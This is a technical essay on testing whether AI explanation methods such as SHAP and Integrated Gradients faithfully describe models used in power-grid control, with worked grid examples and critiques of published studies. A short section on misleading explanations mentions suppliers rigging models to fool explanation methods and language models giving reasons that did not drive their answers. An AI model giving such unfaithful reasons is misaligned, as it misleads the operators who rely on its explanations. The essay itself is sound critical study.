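# Detecting False and Misleading AI Explanations in Power Grids and Other Critical Infrastructure

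## AI explanations in infrastructure control and the ways they can be wrong

Operators of power grids, water plants and other critical infrastructure use machine-learning models to predict trouble, weigh options and raise alarms. Many of these models are too complicated for a person to read. A model might add together several hundred decision trees or be a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and an engineer cannot tell by inspecting it why it flagged one substation and not another. Engineers therefore add an explanation, which is any account of why a model gave a particular output. It can take the form of scores, a statement of what would have changed the output, or ordinary text. Researchers call the field explainable AI. Its central difficulty is that people in control rooms act on explanations, which can be wrong even when the output is right.

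### Where AI enters, and why operators want reasons

Machine learning is attractive for stability screening mainly because it is fast. After a short circuit, protection equipment must clear the fault quickly, before generators fall out of step with one another. The longest fault that an operating state can survive is its critical clearing time, which engineers find by simulating longer and longer faults until a generator loses synchronism. These simulations take a lot of computing, and wind and solar power multiply the operating states worth checking. In *Using SHAP Values and Machine Learning to Understand Trends*, Hamilton and Papadopoulos (2023) trained models to predict the critical clearing time at every bus (a point where lines, generators and loads meet) of a 39-bus test network, using only quantities that an operator could read before any fault.

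Learned models can also replace the optimal power flow calculation, which finds the cheapest generator settings that keep every line within its limits. Anomaly detectors learn normal plant behaviour and raise an alarm when readings depart from it. Language-model assistants describe conditions and give advice in sentences. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI to support grid operators in real time.

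Human operators still control the grid. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), chief strategy officer of the US grid operator PJM, ruled out autonomous operation and called the operator's discretion "more important than ever". The operator's decisions therefore depend heavily on what the operator sees.

People also want reasons because they have to answer for the result. Building managers are legally responsible for safety and must account for failures to tenants or regulators, according to *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026). In Great Britain, the system operator has faced pressure over "skips", where it passes over a power source that looks cheaper and uses a more expensive one. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (Fritz and Bukhsh, 2025) describes how this pressure led the operator to publish its balancing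 actions, the reasons for them and the alternatives it rejected. When a plant alarm goes off, an anomaly score alone rarely helps anyone decide what to do, according to the *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), but an explanation may help staff tell a cyberattack from a physical fault. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

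A wrong explanation can cause damage that a missing one would not. Suppose a screening model correctly warns that the grid is close to instability, but the explanation identifies the wrong generator. The operator turns that generator down and thinks the problem is solved, but the grid is still close to instability. The same mistake before a switching action could lead the operator to disconnect a line the area depended on. At a water plant, an alarm that identifies the wrong sensor sends the crew to a working valve while the faulty one keeps running.

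### Scores, counterfactuals and text

An attribution scores how much each input contributed to one output. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), is the dominant attribution method in energy research. Arabzadeh and Frank reviewed 50 forecasting studies in *A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting* (2025) and found that 62% used methods that explain a finished model from the outside, most often SHAP. They also identified the lack of rigorous tests of whether the explanations are correct as a critical gap.

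SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for splitting a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the inputs and the winnings are the prediction. Begin with no inputs revealed, reveal them one at a time, and note how far the prediction moves when input *i* appears. The size of that move can depend on which inputs came earlier, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average. In symbols:

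$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\Big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)\Big]$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *f*(*x*<sub>*S*</sub>) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* have their actual values. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. A model with 30 inputs has more than 500 million such groups for each input, so software usually works from a sample of them, as *RelShap* (2026) notes.

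The scores in a SHAP chart, added to a baseline (the average prediction when no inputs are known), equal the prediction. Many other ways of dividing the prediction among the inputs would give the same total, so a matching total does not show that the individual scores are right.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the answers, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original case. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. Someone has to decide how close a copy must be to carry much weight, and Hamilton and Papadopoulos regard this choice of neighbourhood as a key weakness of the method. If the model being explained is highly non-linear even near the case, a faithful linear explanation may not exist, though *Why Should I Trust You?*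 points out that one can measure how well the linear model fits and show the user the result.

Integrated Gradients scores each input by averaging the slope of the model's output with respect to that input along a straight path from reference values to the actual ones, then multiplying the average by the change in that input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They use the whole path because the output may level off before the end, where the slope can then be zero. Using only that final slope would give a score of zero to an input that had changed the output. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends of the path.

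Two explanation methods can each account for the full change in a model's output from its reference value and still divide the credit differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. The capacity of a power route limited by the lower of two equipment ratings is such a function. With ratings of 1 and 3, and a reference of zero for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller rating, while a Shapley calculation splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The first is surely more useful to an operator deciding which piece of equipment to upgrade, but the second is also arithmetically valid.

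A counterfactual explanation states the smallest input change that would have changed the output. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

Fritz and Bukhsh built the equivalent for grid dispatch. In their five-bus example, the cheapest generator ran at 233.8 megawatts (MW) although it could produce 500, and a user wants to know why it did not reach at least 400. It would have done so if demand at one node had been 190 MW instead of 140. The extra demand relieves a different line from the one with the highest congestion price, so a person who went by the prices would have looked at the wrong line. The answer depends on what the questioner allows to vary. Fritz and Bukhsh let only demand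 change, and a search over generators' bids could have produced a different, equally correct explanation.

Their counterfactual comes from solving the dispatch problem itself. Using a learned model adds a risk, because Wachter and colleagues note that such statements describe beliefs that "need not reflect reality". *Restoring Feasibility in Power Grid Optimization* (2025) uses counterfactuals to search for small changes in load that would make an impossible dispatch case workable. A classifier could change its output to "workable" at a load that leaves the real network just as overloaded, and the counterfactual would still describe the classifier correctly.

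The third form is a textual explanation, which gives reasons in ordinary language. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) combines a neural network that classifies electrical faults from six measurements with SHAP scores and automatically generated text. The text adds a second possible source of error, because it can misrepresent the scores, which may already misrepresent the network. According to the paper, explanation methods may not exactly reproduce a model's decision mechanism in complex cases.

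### Inputs that the real system never produces

The Shapley formula requires the model's output when some inputs are unknown, but most models cannot run with missing inputs, so SHAP fills them in from background data, a set of reference cases. It usually does this with a shortcut that Lundberg and Lee describe, which treats the inputs as independent and ignores the values already in place. To explain a forecast for 2 a.m. in winter, SHAP may keep the time of day but take the solar output from noon in July. The model still returns a number for this combination, which has never occurred on any grid, and SHAP includes that number in its average. LIME can have the same problem when it changes inputs separately.

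Such unrealistic inputs matter because models aren't trained to give sensible outputs on them. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated in 2017 that these inputs might distort Shapley scores. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) showed that they can produce incorrect explanations and hide a model's dependence on a sensitive input. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a model that matches the true function on all realistic data but differs from it elsewhere. The model's Shapley values may be drastically different from those of the true function. An ordinary accuracy test would not detect this because the test data contain only realistic cases, and a dishonest builder can exploit the gap.

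One could instead fill the blanks with values that fit the known ones, such as zero sunshine for a winter night. This keeps the inputs realistic but changes what the scores mean, because an input that the model ignores can now receive credit if it is correlated with one the model uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither method is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or the data behind it.

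### A worked case on nine buses

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Power Systems* (Hamilton, Stiasny and colleagues, 2022) tests SHAP on a problem where the right answer is known from physics. The test network has nine buses, three generators and a fixed total demand of 315 MW. For each of 1,001 scenarios, the researchers drew the outputs of generators 2 and 3 independently from 0 to 500 MW, and generator 1, the slack generator, made up the difference. They calculated the flow on every line with a simplified power-flow model, in which line flows depend linearly on generator outputs. They then trained a separate ensemble of decision trees for each line to predict its flow from the outputs of generators 2 and 3 alone.

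In one scenario generator 2 produces 15.0 MW and generator 3 produces 267.8 MW, and the model for the line between buses 4 and 5 predicts −29.9 MW. The minus sign means that power runs from bus 5 towards bus 4. SHAP breaks the prediction down like this:

$$-102.3+82.6-10.2=-29.9\ \text{MW}$$

The first number is the baseline, the model's average prediction. Generator 2 accounts for the +82.6 and generator 3 for the −10.2.

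The researchers checked such scores against the network using power transfer distribution factors. Each factor gives the change in flow on a line per extra megawatt injected at a bus, with the slack generator reducing its output by the same amount. For line 4-5, the network equations give factors of −0.3613 at bus 2 and −0.6152 at bus 3.

The link to SHAP is short. Suppose the model is linear, *f*(*x*) = *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> + *b*. Switching generator 2 from a background value to its actual value changes the prediction by *w*<sub>2</sub> times the difference, whatever generator 3 is doing. The order in which inputs appear therefore makes no difference, and the grand average over orderings and background cases collapses to

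$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$$

where the last term is the input's average. Raise *x*<sub>*i*</sub> by one megawatt and the score moves by *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. Since the model predicts line flow from generator output, *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the distribution factor. Independence comes in through the fill-in step. If the output of generator 2 carried information about generator 3, and the calculation took account of it, part of one generator's effect would land in the other's score.

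The published numbers fit the formula, and dividing each score by its factor recovers the averages behind them:

| | Generator 2 | Generator 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Output in this scenario | 15.0 MW | 267.8 MW |
| Average output implied by the score | 243.6 MW | 251.2 MW |
| Distance from average | −228.6 MW | +16.6 MW |
| Distribution factor | −0.3613 | −0.6152 |
| SHAP value (distance × factor) | +82.6 MW | −10.2 MW |

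Hamilton and colleagues went the other way. They fitted straight lines to the SHAP values from their scenarios and read off the slopes, which came to −0.3613 and −0.6151. Across all nine lines of the network no recovered factor was off by more than 0.0001. A tree ensemble is not a linear formula, but this one had learned a linear relationship closely enough for the result to carry over. (The paper's formula for a linear model gives the baseline as the constant *b*. That would be about 140 MW here, the flow with both generators off. The sum only works with the average prediction, −102.3.)

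The averages in the table deserve a second look. Together they come to about 495 MW, against a demand of 315, so in the average case generator 1 would have to swallow 180 MW instead of producing anything. The same is true, to some degree, of roughly four-fifths of all the combinations in the sampling range. No operator would run a grid like that. It does no harm to the slopes, because the simplified equations are linear everywhere, sensible or not. It matters a good deal for the scores. Set both averages to 100 MW, which the demand could absorb, and the same model gives

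$$42.6+30.7-103.2=-29.9\ \text{MW}$$

Generator 3 now has by far the larger influence. The ranking flipped because of the background data, with the grid, the model and the prediction unchanged.

Outside the linear case, the slopes also lose their guarantee. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs, as when electrical power is calculated as voltage times current. If the current is 20 amperes now and 100 on average, one more volt adds 20 watts. But the SHAP value for voltage has a slope of 60 watts per volt, because half of the orderings reveal the voltage while the current is still at its average, and the other half reveal it after the current is set to its present value. An operator who read that slope as the physical sensitivity would overestimate it by a factor of three. Real grids have many such interactions, and their generators and loads also tend to vary together, which violates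 the independence condition. Hamilton and colleagues limit the strict result to linear models and leave harder problems to future work.

### Three separate questions

An AI explanation raises three separate questions: whether the explanation matches the model, whether the model matches the physics, and whether the operator reads the explanation correctly. These questions are easy to confuse, particularly after an example in which the answer to the first two is yes.

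An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually drove the model's output, and plausible if it looks right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people trust it when they shouldn't. The fault-classification paper makes the mistake of treating plausibility as evidence of faithfulness when it accepts two voltage readings as the reasons for a correct decision partly because they make physical sense. Those readings may well have been the reasons, but a network can also reach the right answer in a way that makes no physical sense. Fluent prose makes this mistake more tempting, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*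 (2024) argues that language models and the research on them both favour explanations that sound good over ones that accurately describe how the model reached its output.

An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful to how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, while learning nothing true about how the system works. They advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ from one region of inputs to another. This seems right for a grid, where an explanation method might be faithful enough on an ordinary afternoon but fail close to the stability limit, when operators need it most.

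A perfectly faithful explanation can describe a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on data held back from training. The explanation method LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The explanation was useful because it exposed a model that nobody should have deployed. But an unfaithful explanation of a good model can look the same, because it can also give a high score to something irrelevant. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no experimental test they could think of could distinguish a faulty model from a faulty attribution method.

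Engineers who work on infrastructure have an advantage in checking AI explanations because they often have equations or equipment records to compare them with, but they have to make the comparison. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) notes that power-system studies often interpret inputs with high scores as critical parts of the system because disturbing them changes the model's output. That change shows that the inputs matter to the model, but the finding applies to the grid only if the model represents the grid accurately.

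The nine-bus case shows that an operator can misread an explanation even when every earlier step has gone well. Generator 2 has a score of +82.6 MW because it is running far below its average. Each extra megawatt from it lowers the flow by 0.3613 MW. An operator who misread the positive score might raise generator 2 to increase the flow, but this would take the flow further below −29.9 MW and load the line more heavily. Overall rankings can also mislead. Hamilton and colleagues found generator 3 to be the more important input across all the scenarios, but generator 2 has the larger score in this one, so an operator who relied on the general chart would rank the two in the wrong order here.

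### Misleading and deceptive explanations

An explanation is misleading if it leads its reader to a false belief about the decision, whatever the cause. For example, the +82.6 misleads an operator who takes it for a sensitivity, though nobody intended it to. A misleading explanation is deceptive if someone designed it to mislead, or if it comes from a system that someone trained or prompted to mislead.

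Unintentional errors in explanations often come from the explanation method, which may use unrealistic inputs or badly chosen background data, or fit a straight line to a curve. A supplier who wants to hide what a model relies on can make it behave differently on inputs that only an explanation method would try. Someone with access to the sensor data might alter readings so that the alarm still sounds but the explanation points to the wrong cause. Even without tampering, a language model can give reasons that did not drive its answer, including in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering.

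These errors may all look the same to an operator, who sees the wrong item at the top of a list, but they need different remedies. For example, better background data will not stop a dishonest supplier, and an audit of the supplier's model will not find a tampered sensor.

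## Grid stability predictors checked against known physics

On the nine-bus network, SHAP recovered the right sensitivities because the flow equations were linear and the generators varied independently. By contrast, no simple formula predicts whether a network will stay stable after a short circuit, which makes a model that replaces the simulations useful but also difficult to check.

*Assessing Explanations of Graph Neural Networks for Dynamic Stability Assessment* (Sadric, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually thorough test of whether explanations match a graph neural network and whether the network matches the physics. This type of model treats buses as points and power lines as the links between them. It holds a list of numbers for each bus and repeatedly updates them using the numbers of neighbouring buses and lines. Nobody knows the right explanation for a stability prediction,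 so the researchers began with a problem whose correct explanation can be derived from an equation.

### A benchmark with a known equation

The benchmark was a 39-bus test grid. Sadric and colleagues generated 1,000 operating states by varying loads and generator outputs by up to 30% and solving for the resulting flows. The network had to predict the active power at each bus, which is the power that does useful work. The physics is

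$$P_i=\sum_{j\in N_i}V_iV_j\big(G_{ij}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)+B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)\big)$$

*V* is the voltage magnitude at a bus, *θ* is the phase angle (the timing of its alternating voltage), *G* and *B* describe the line between two buses, and the sum runs over the direct neighbours of bus *i*. The inputs also included reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing work and does not appear in the equation. The researchers added a dummy input by shuffling the reactive-power values across the samples. This input carries no information, so it should score zero.

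Integrated Gradients passed at bus 16. The voltage angle scored highest, the dummy scored zero, and buses beyond the direct neighbours received no credit. But averaged over all buses, reactive power scored highest. Reactive power has a correlation of 0.722 with active power, and Sadric and colleagues conclude that the network used this correlation.

The researchers present the two results as complementary views, which seems generous to the model. Bus 16 is one of 39 buses, and the average shows that many of the others must look quite different. All six attribution methods the researchers compared ranked reactive power first.

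The explanation methods may have described the network correctly. The equation describes what determines active power in the grid, but the network can use any input that helps it predict. The researchers had also added noise to the voltages and angles, so a network that used only the physically correct inputs would have lost some accuracy, and using reactive power could have recovered part of it. If that is what happened, the explanation was faithful and the model was physically wrong. A direct check would be to change the reactive-power input while holding the others fixed and see whether the prediction changes. No real grid could be in that state, but the test would still show whether the network uses reactive power.

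The dummy test is also easy to pass, since a method that gave every input a score of zero would pass it. A shuffled input is unrelated to everything else, whereas the troublesome inputs in power systems are usually correlated with a real cause. Reactive power was the harder test here, though the researchers had not introduced it as one.

### Predicting whether a grid rides through a fault

The stability data came from Nauck, Büttner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the Fault-Ride-Through Probability of Inverter-Dominated Power Grids Using Machine Learning*. They built 1,000 synthetic grids of 70 to 80 buses that run entirely on renewable energy. Inverters, the power electronics that connect sources such as solar panels to the grid, replace conventional generators. For each bus, they simulated how the grid behaves from 1,000 states that a fault at that bus might leave it in. The fault-ride-through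 probability is the fraction of these simulations in which voltages and frequencies stayed within limits across the whole grid. Simulating one grid takes about 50 hours of processor time, while a trained neural network predicts the probabilities in less than a second.

The best network in the study by Sadric and colleagues had a skill score of 0.903. The score is based on *R*², the share of the variation in the target that a model accounts for:

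$$\text{skill}=\frac{R^2_{\text{model}}-R^2_{\text{linear}}}{1-R^2_{\text{linear}}}$$

The skill score is 0 for a simple linear regression and 1 for a perfect model. Linear regression reached an *R*² of about 0.62 on this problem, and the network reached 0.965.

According to the attributions, the network relied mainly on bus type, meaning whether each bus was a load or an inverter. The inverter's time constant ranked second. This is a control setting, and a longer time constant makes a bus more stable. Active power, reactive power and the summed properties of the adjoining lines scored close to zero. The researchers supported this with an ablation, retraining the network on selected inputs. They reported an *R*² of 0.90 with bus type only and about 0.02 with continuous inputs only.

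The appendix makes the comparison less clean than it sounds:

| Inputs used in training | *R*² |
|---|---|
| All nine bus inputs and all five line inputs | 0.967 |
| All nine bus inputs, no line inputs | 0.925 |
| Three bus-type indicators and all five line inputs | 0.901 |
| Inverter indicator alone | 0.806 |
| Three continuous bus inputs and all five line inputs | 0.023 |
| Three continuous bus inputs alone | 0.024 |

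The "type only" network still received every line input, including the active and reactive power on each line. The runs that scored 0.02 had three continuous bus inputs, although the data set has five, not counting the time constant. Every network in the table also received the grid's layout.

The main finding still holds. Without bus type or the time constant, the network could predict almost nothing, and a single indicator for inverters, combined with the layout, gave a score of 0.806. The claim that continuous inputs hardly matter is weaker. Adding the line inputs to a network that already had all the bus inputs more than halved the unexplained variation, from 7.5% to 3.3%. The line inputs did not help without bus type, so they seem to matter in combination with it, but Sadric and colleagues left the attribution of line inputs to future work. Because power is conserved, a bus's active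 power also equals the sum of the flows on its lines, so a network given those flows may use the same information without relying on the bus-level figure.

Retraining is also limited because it measures how much information an input adds for a new network, not what the original network used. The new network can find a substitute for whatever the researchers removed.

The chart of average scores also leaves out what made the graph network better than its competitors. Sadric and colleagues found that bus type also dominated in a model of boosted decision trees, which had no access to the grid's layout and reached an *R*² of only 0.63. They take this as confirmation that the pattern comes from the data and the physics. They may be right, but the two models have nearly the same explanation even though the graph network accounts for a further third of all the variation in the target. An operator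 who saw only the explanations could not tell which model to use.

Explanations of individual buses were more informative. For a typical bus, about 45% of the attribution went to the bus's own inputs. For the most stable inverters and least stable loads, direct neighbours received more attribution than the bus itself. This fits the grid's layout, since 84% of the neighbours of the least stable loads were inverters, compared with 50% for loads in general. But the network's squared error for the most stable inverters was about nine times its average for inverters, so even a faithful explanation of one of those predictions could be explaining a wrong prediction.

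### What agreement between methods shows

Agreement between Integrated Gradients and Shapley sampling does not show that either is correct, although Sadric and colleagues argue that it "validates both sets of attributions" because the methods have different theoretical foundations. For a linear model, both methods multiply an input's weight by its distance from a reference value. A simpler method, Input × Gradient, does the same when the reference is zero. These three methods agreed most closely in the study, most likely because the network responds to its bus inputs in a roughly linear way, so the three formulas give nearly the same result. If so, their agreement is little more evidence than the result of one method alone.

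When explanation methods use the same reference value, any fault in that value affects all of them. The researchers rescaled every input to an average of zero and then used zero as the reference for Integrated Gradients, so the reference represents an average bus. In this data set, an average bus is part load and part inverter. No such bus exists, so the calculation starts from an unrealistic input.

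Even when most explanation methods agree, they can be wrong. Most of the gradient methods gave the time constant a negative average score, but longer time constants make inverters more stable, so an engineer would expect the positive score that one method, Deconvolution, gave. The negative scores probably arise because the data set records the time constant of every load as zero. Any other value therefore marks the bus as an inverter, and inverters are less stable than loads. An engineer who shortened the time constant because of the negative scores would make the grid less stable.

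Another method, Guided Backpropagation, passed the dummy test like all the others but reversed the signs for both loads and inverters. Sadric and colleagues attributed this to a known fault in how it calculates gradients. GNNExplainer, the most widely used method designed for graph networks, matched the rest only with one particular learning rate and number of training steps, and gave unstable scores otherwise. The researchers sensibly left it out of their main analysis. If they had included it with settings chosen because they matched, its agreement with the other methods would have been a result of that choice.

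Disagreement between methods is common outside power systems too. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that popular methods often differ over which inputs matter most, and that practitioners have no principled way to choose between them. When methods disagree, the explanation an engineer sees depends on a choice somebody made, but this does not prove that one method is broken. In the earlier example of two equipment ratings, there were two valid ways to divide the credit between them.

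An older check tests an explanation method without comparing it to others. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and also trained models on shuffled labels. An explanation that looks the same afterwards can hardly be describing what the model learned. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers.

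Later work made the test look less decisive. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the result depends partly on the task, so a method may fail because of the images rather than a flaw in the method. Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that much of a network's internal activity survives when only the upper layers are randomized, so even a good explanation may change little. They also found that the test favours noisy methods. Failing the test is still a reason for suspicion, but passing it shows only that the explanation depends on the network's weights.

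### Two generators that always move together

In the nine-bus network, a model can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. If generators 2 and 3 always produce the same output, as two identical units under one controller might, the correct weights for the line between buses 4 and 5 are still −0.3613 and −0.6152. But any two weights that add up to −0.9765 fit the training data equally well, because the two outputs never vary separately. The physical model has the correct weights, and the lopsided model puts the whole weight on generator 2.

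Now let both generators run at 350 MW, against an average of 250 MW. (The demand on this network could not absorb that much, but the round numbers keep the arithmetic simple.)

| | Physical model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for generators 2 and 3 | −0.3613, −0.6152 | −0.9765, 0 |
| Score for generator 2 | −36.1 MW | −97.7 MW |
| Score for generator 3 | −61.5 MW | 0 MW |
| Total change from the average prediction | −97.7 MW | −97.7 MW |
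| Predicted change if generator 3 alone rises by 50 MW | −30.8 MW | 0 MW |

Both sets of scores are faithful. The lopsided model ignores generator 3, and its explanation correctly shows this. Test accuracy can't distinguish the models, because their predictions are identical whenever the generators move together. The explanations also pass other checks, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree exactly on each model, a shuffled dummy input with no weight scores zero, and randomising the weights changes the scores. Retraining without generator 3 doesn't reduce accuracy, but neither does retraining without generator 2. The weights also aren't restricted to sensible values. A model with weights of +1 and −1.9765 would fit just as well, and its explanation would show generator 2 pushing the flow in the wrong direction.

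Filling in missing inputs with realistic values makes the problem harder to see. Each generator's output determines the other's, and a Shapley calculation that accounts for this gives each generator −48.8 MW in both models, so the scores can no longer distinguish a correct model from an incorrect one.

A single power-flow run reveals the lopsided model's error. If generator 3's output rises by 50 MW and generator 2's stays the same, the equations give a change of −30.8 MW on the line, but the model predicts no change. The test works because it breaks the pattern in the training data. A trip of either generator would also break that pattern, but until one happened, the model's predictions would be very accurate.

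The fault-ride-through data has a similar problem. Each bus there is a load, an inverter or the slack bus, so the three type indicators always add up to one. The network could encode the difference between loads and inverters in either indicator or in both. A strong positive score for "load" and a strong negative score for "inverter" may therefore be a single finding, even though they look like two.

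Correlated inputs can also make an explanation reverse cause and effect. Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut (2021), in *Revealing drivers and risks for power grid frequency stability with explainable AI*, applied SHAP to a model of frequency changes in three European grids. When fast-reacting plants increased their output, the model generally predicted a more positive frequency jump, but the relationship was reversed for British gas plants, which are also fast. Kruse and colleagues explained that gas plants supply most of Britain's balancing reserve, so the plants were responding to the frequency. A reader who had the SHAP chart but lacked their knowledge of the British grid might have tried to steady the frequency by holding back the plants that were correcting it.

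Tampering with an influential input may set off an anomaly detector, so influence alone does not make an input vulnerable. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* therefore divides each input's influence by a measure of how easily a detector would notice a change to it.

### Deleting what the explanation highlights

The most common numerical test of faithfulness removes the highlighted inputs and checks whether the output changes. Bosso, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Power Grid Fault Detection*, applied it to networks that locate short circuits from voltage measurements. An explanation in their study picks out a part *S* of the grid *G*. Over *N* cases, the score is

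$$\text{fidelity}^{+}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(\hat y_i^{\,G\setminus S}=\hat y_i\big)$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the network gives the same fault location after the deletion, and 0 otherwise. A score near 1 means the highlighted part was necessary for the prediction. The reverse test measures whether the highlighted part was sufficient by keeping only that part and checking whether the prediction stays the same.

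An input can be sufficient for a model's output without being necessary. Suppose a model gives a warning when either of two lines is overloaded, and both are. Deleting one line's data leaves the warning in place, so neither line is necessary, though either would be sufficient alone. An explanation that named only one of them would fail the deletion test even though it contained nothing false.

Bosso and colleagues compared seven methods of explaining a fault locator's predictions with random selections of lines. Integrated Gradients did best on a 34-bus and a 123-bus distribution network. Most of the other gradient methods did no better than chance on the 34-bus network, the simplest of the three tested. GNNExplainer often found lines that were sufficient for a prediction, but it was among the worst at finding necessary ones. The explanations were generally poorer on the larger networks,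 although the fault locator still worked well there.

Deleting lines creates grids that the model never saw in training, so its output may change because the input is unfamiliar, even if the deleted lines were unimportant. The random baseline gives some idea of the size of this effect because random deletions also create unfamiliar inputs, though they may be unfamiliar in a different way. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison with random evidence in a general safety benchmark for graph models.

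Sadric and colleagues did not report a fidelity score for their stability predictor. They describe adapting existing frameworks to this kind of task as an open problem. The formula above counts changed labels, but their network predicts a probability for each bus. Measuring how much that probability changes after a deletion would be a reasonable start.

Fidelity would not have exposed the lopsided model. Removing its input for generator 2 ruins the prediction and removing its input for generator 3 does nothing, as its explanation implies, so the explanation's fidelity score would be excellent.

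### Comparing explanations with simulated cascades

Varbella, Amara and colleagues (2024) built a more ambitious benchmark, *PowerGraph*, which supplies a correct explanation based on physics for every case. They simulated cascading failures on three standard test grids and a model of the British transmission system. In a cascading failure, the loss of one or more lines overloads others until customers lose power. Whenever a cascade left demand unserved, they treated the lines that had tripped during it as the correct explanation. They could then score an explanation both by how well it matched the tripped lines and by the deletion test.

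Most methods did well on one score and badly on the other. Integrated Gradients and Saliency, a plain gradient method, gave the most faithful explanations on the three standard grids, but those explanations included none of the tripped lines. More surprisingly, the tripped lines themselves failed the deletion test on two of the grids and barely passed on the British one. A graph network could evidently predict a cascade without depending on the lines that were about to fail.

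This might happen because the network receives the state of the grid after the first lines have failed but before the cascade. The tripped lines fail later, during the cascade. The network could predict a blackout from heavy loading around the original outage without identifying which lines will trip next. No explanation can highlight the lines that failed first, because they are no longer in the input. The benchmark's ground truth correctly describes the blackout, but it may not describe how the network predicted it.

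Only one method, GSAT, scored well on both counts. It matched the tripped lines with a balanced accuracy of about 0.9 on the 24-bus grid and almost 0.8 on the British grid, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. No method found the tripped lines on the 39-bus and 118-bus grids, but these had only 154 and 11 cases to explain, respectively, so the results are weak evidence about the methods.

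Saliency was among the most faithful methods on the cascade data, but most gradient methods other than Integrated Gradients were no better than chance at explaining fault locations on the 34-bus network. If a method's quality varies this much between two grid problems, Sadric and colleagues' validation on static power flow is weak evidence about a stability predictor. Their static benchmark also had no bus-type indicators or time constants, the two kinds of input that dominate the stability results. The benchmark can rule out a software mistake or a method that fails even on static power flow, but it can't validate the scores on a different network with different inputs.

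Expert review does not fill the gap. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review of graph models in power systems, concludes that domain experts must validate explanations to confirm that they are meaningful for grid operations. Experts are well placed to notice a physically wrong model. But an expert reviewing the cascade data would presumably prefer the explanation that named the tripped lines, even though the network's prediction did not depend on those lines on most of the grids.

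### Line removals that nobody simulated

Sadric and colleagues also used their network to search for improvements. In each of 150 test grids, they found the bus with the lowest predicted stability, removed one line at a time, and ran the network again. They rejected any removal that split the grid, lowered the worst predicted stability in the grid, or reduced any bus's predicted probability by more than 0.05. From the rest, they picked the line whose removal most increased the weakest bus's predicted stability. Removing a line can help because it changes the route that power takes and may relieve a bottleneck. The average predicted gain was 45%.

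This is a counterfactual explanation of the network. The researchers did not simulate the altered grids, so it is unknown whether any real grid would become more stable. They acknowledge this and offer the method as a way to choose candidates for simulation.

The true gain is probably smaller, because choosing extreme predictions favors errors that inflate the result. The network has likely rated the lowest-scoring of the 70 or 80 buses too low, and it has likely overestimated the benefit of the line with the largest predicted benefit.

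The inputs may be a bigger problem. When a line goes out of service, its power moves to other lines, sometimes far away. The neural network takes the flow on every line as an input, but the search that Sadric and colleagues describe doesn't include a step for recalculating those flows. If the remaining lines kept their old values, the inputs described a grid that violates conservation of power. Sadric and colleagues also found that over 80% of the predicted effect stayed at the ends of the removed line and their direct neighbours, and took this as further evidence that the network had learned localised behaviour. Outdated flows would weaken that evidence, because the effect could look local only because the inputs left out changes elsewhere.

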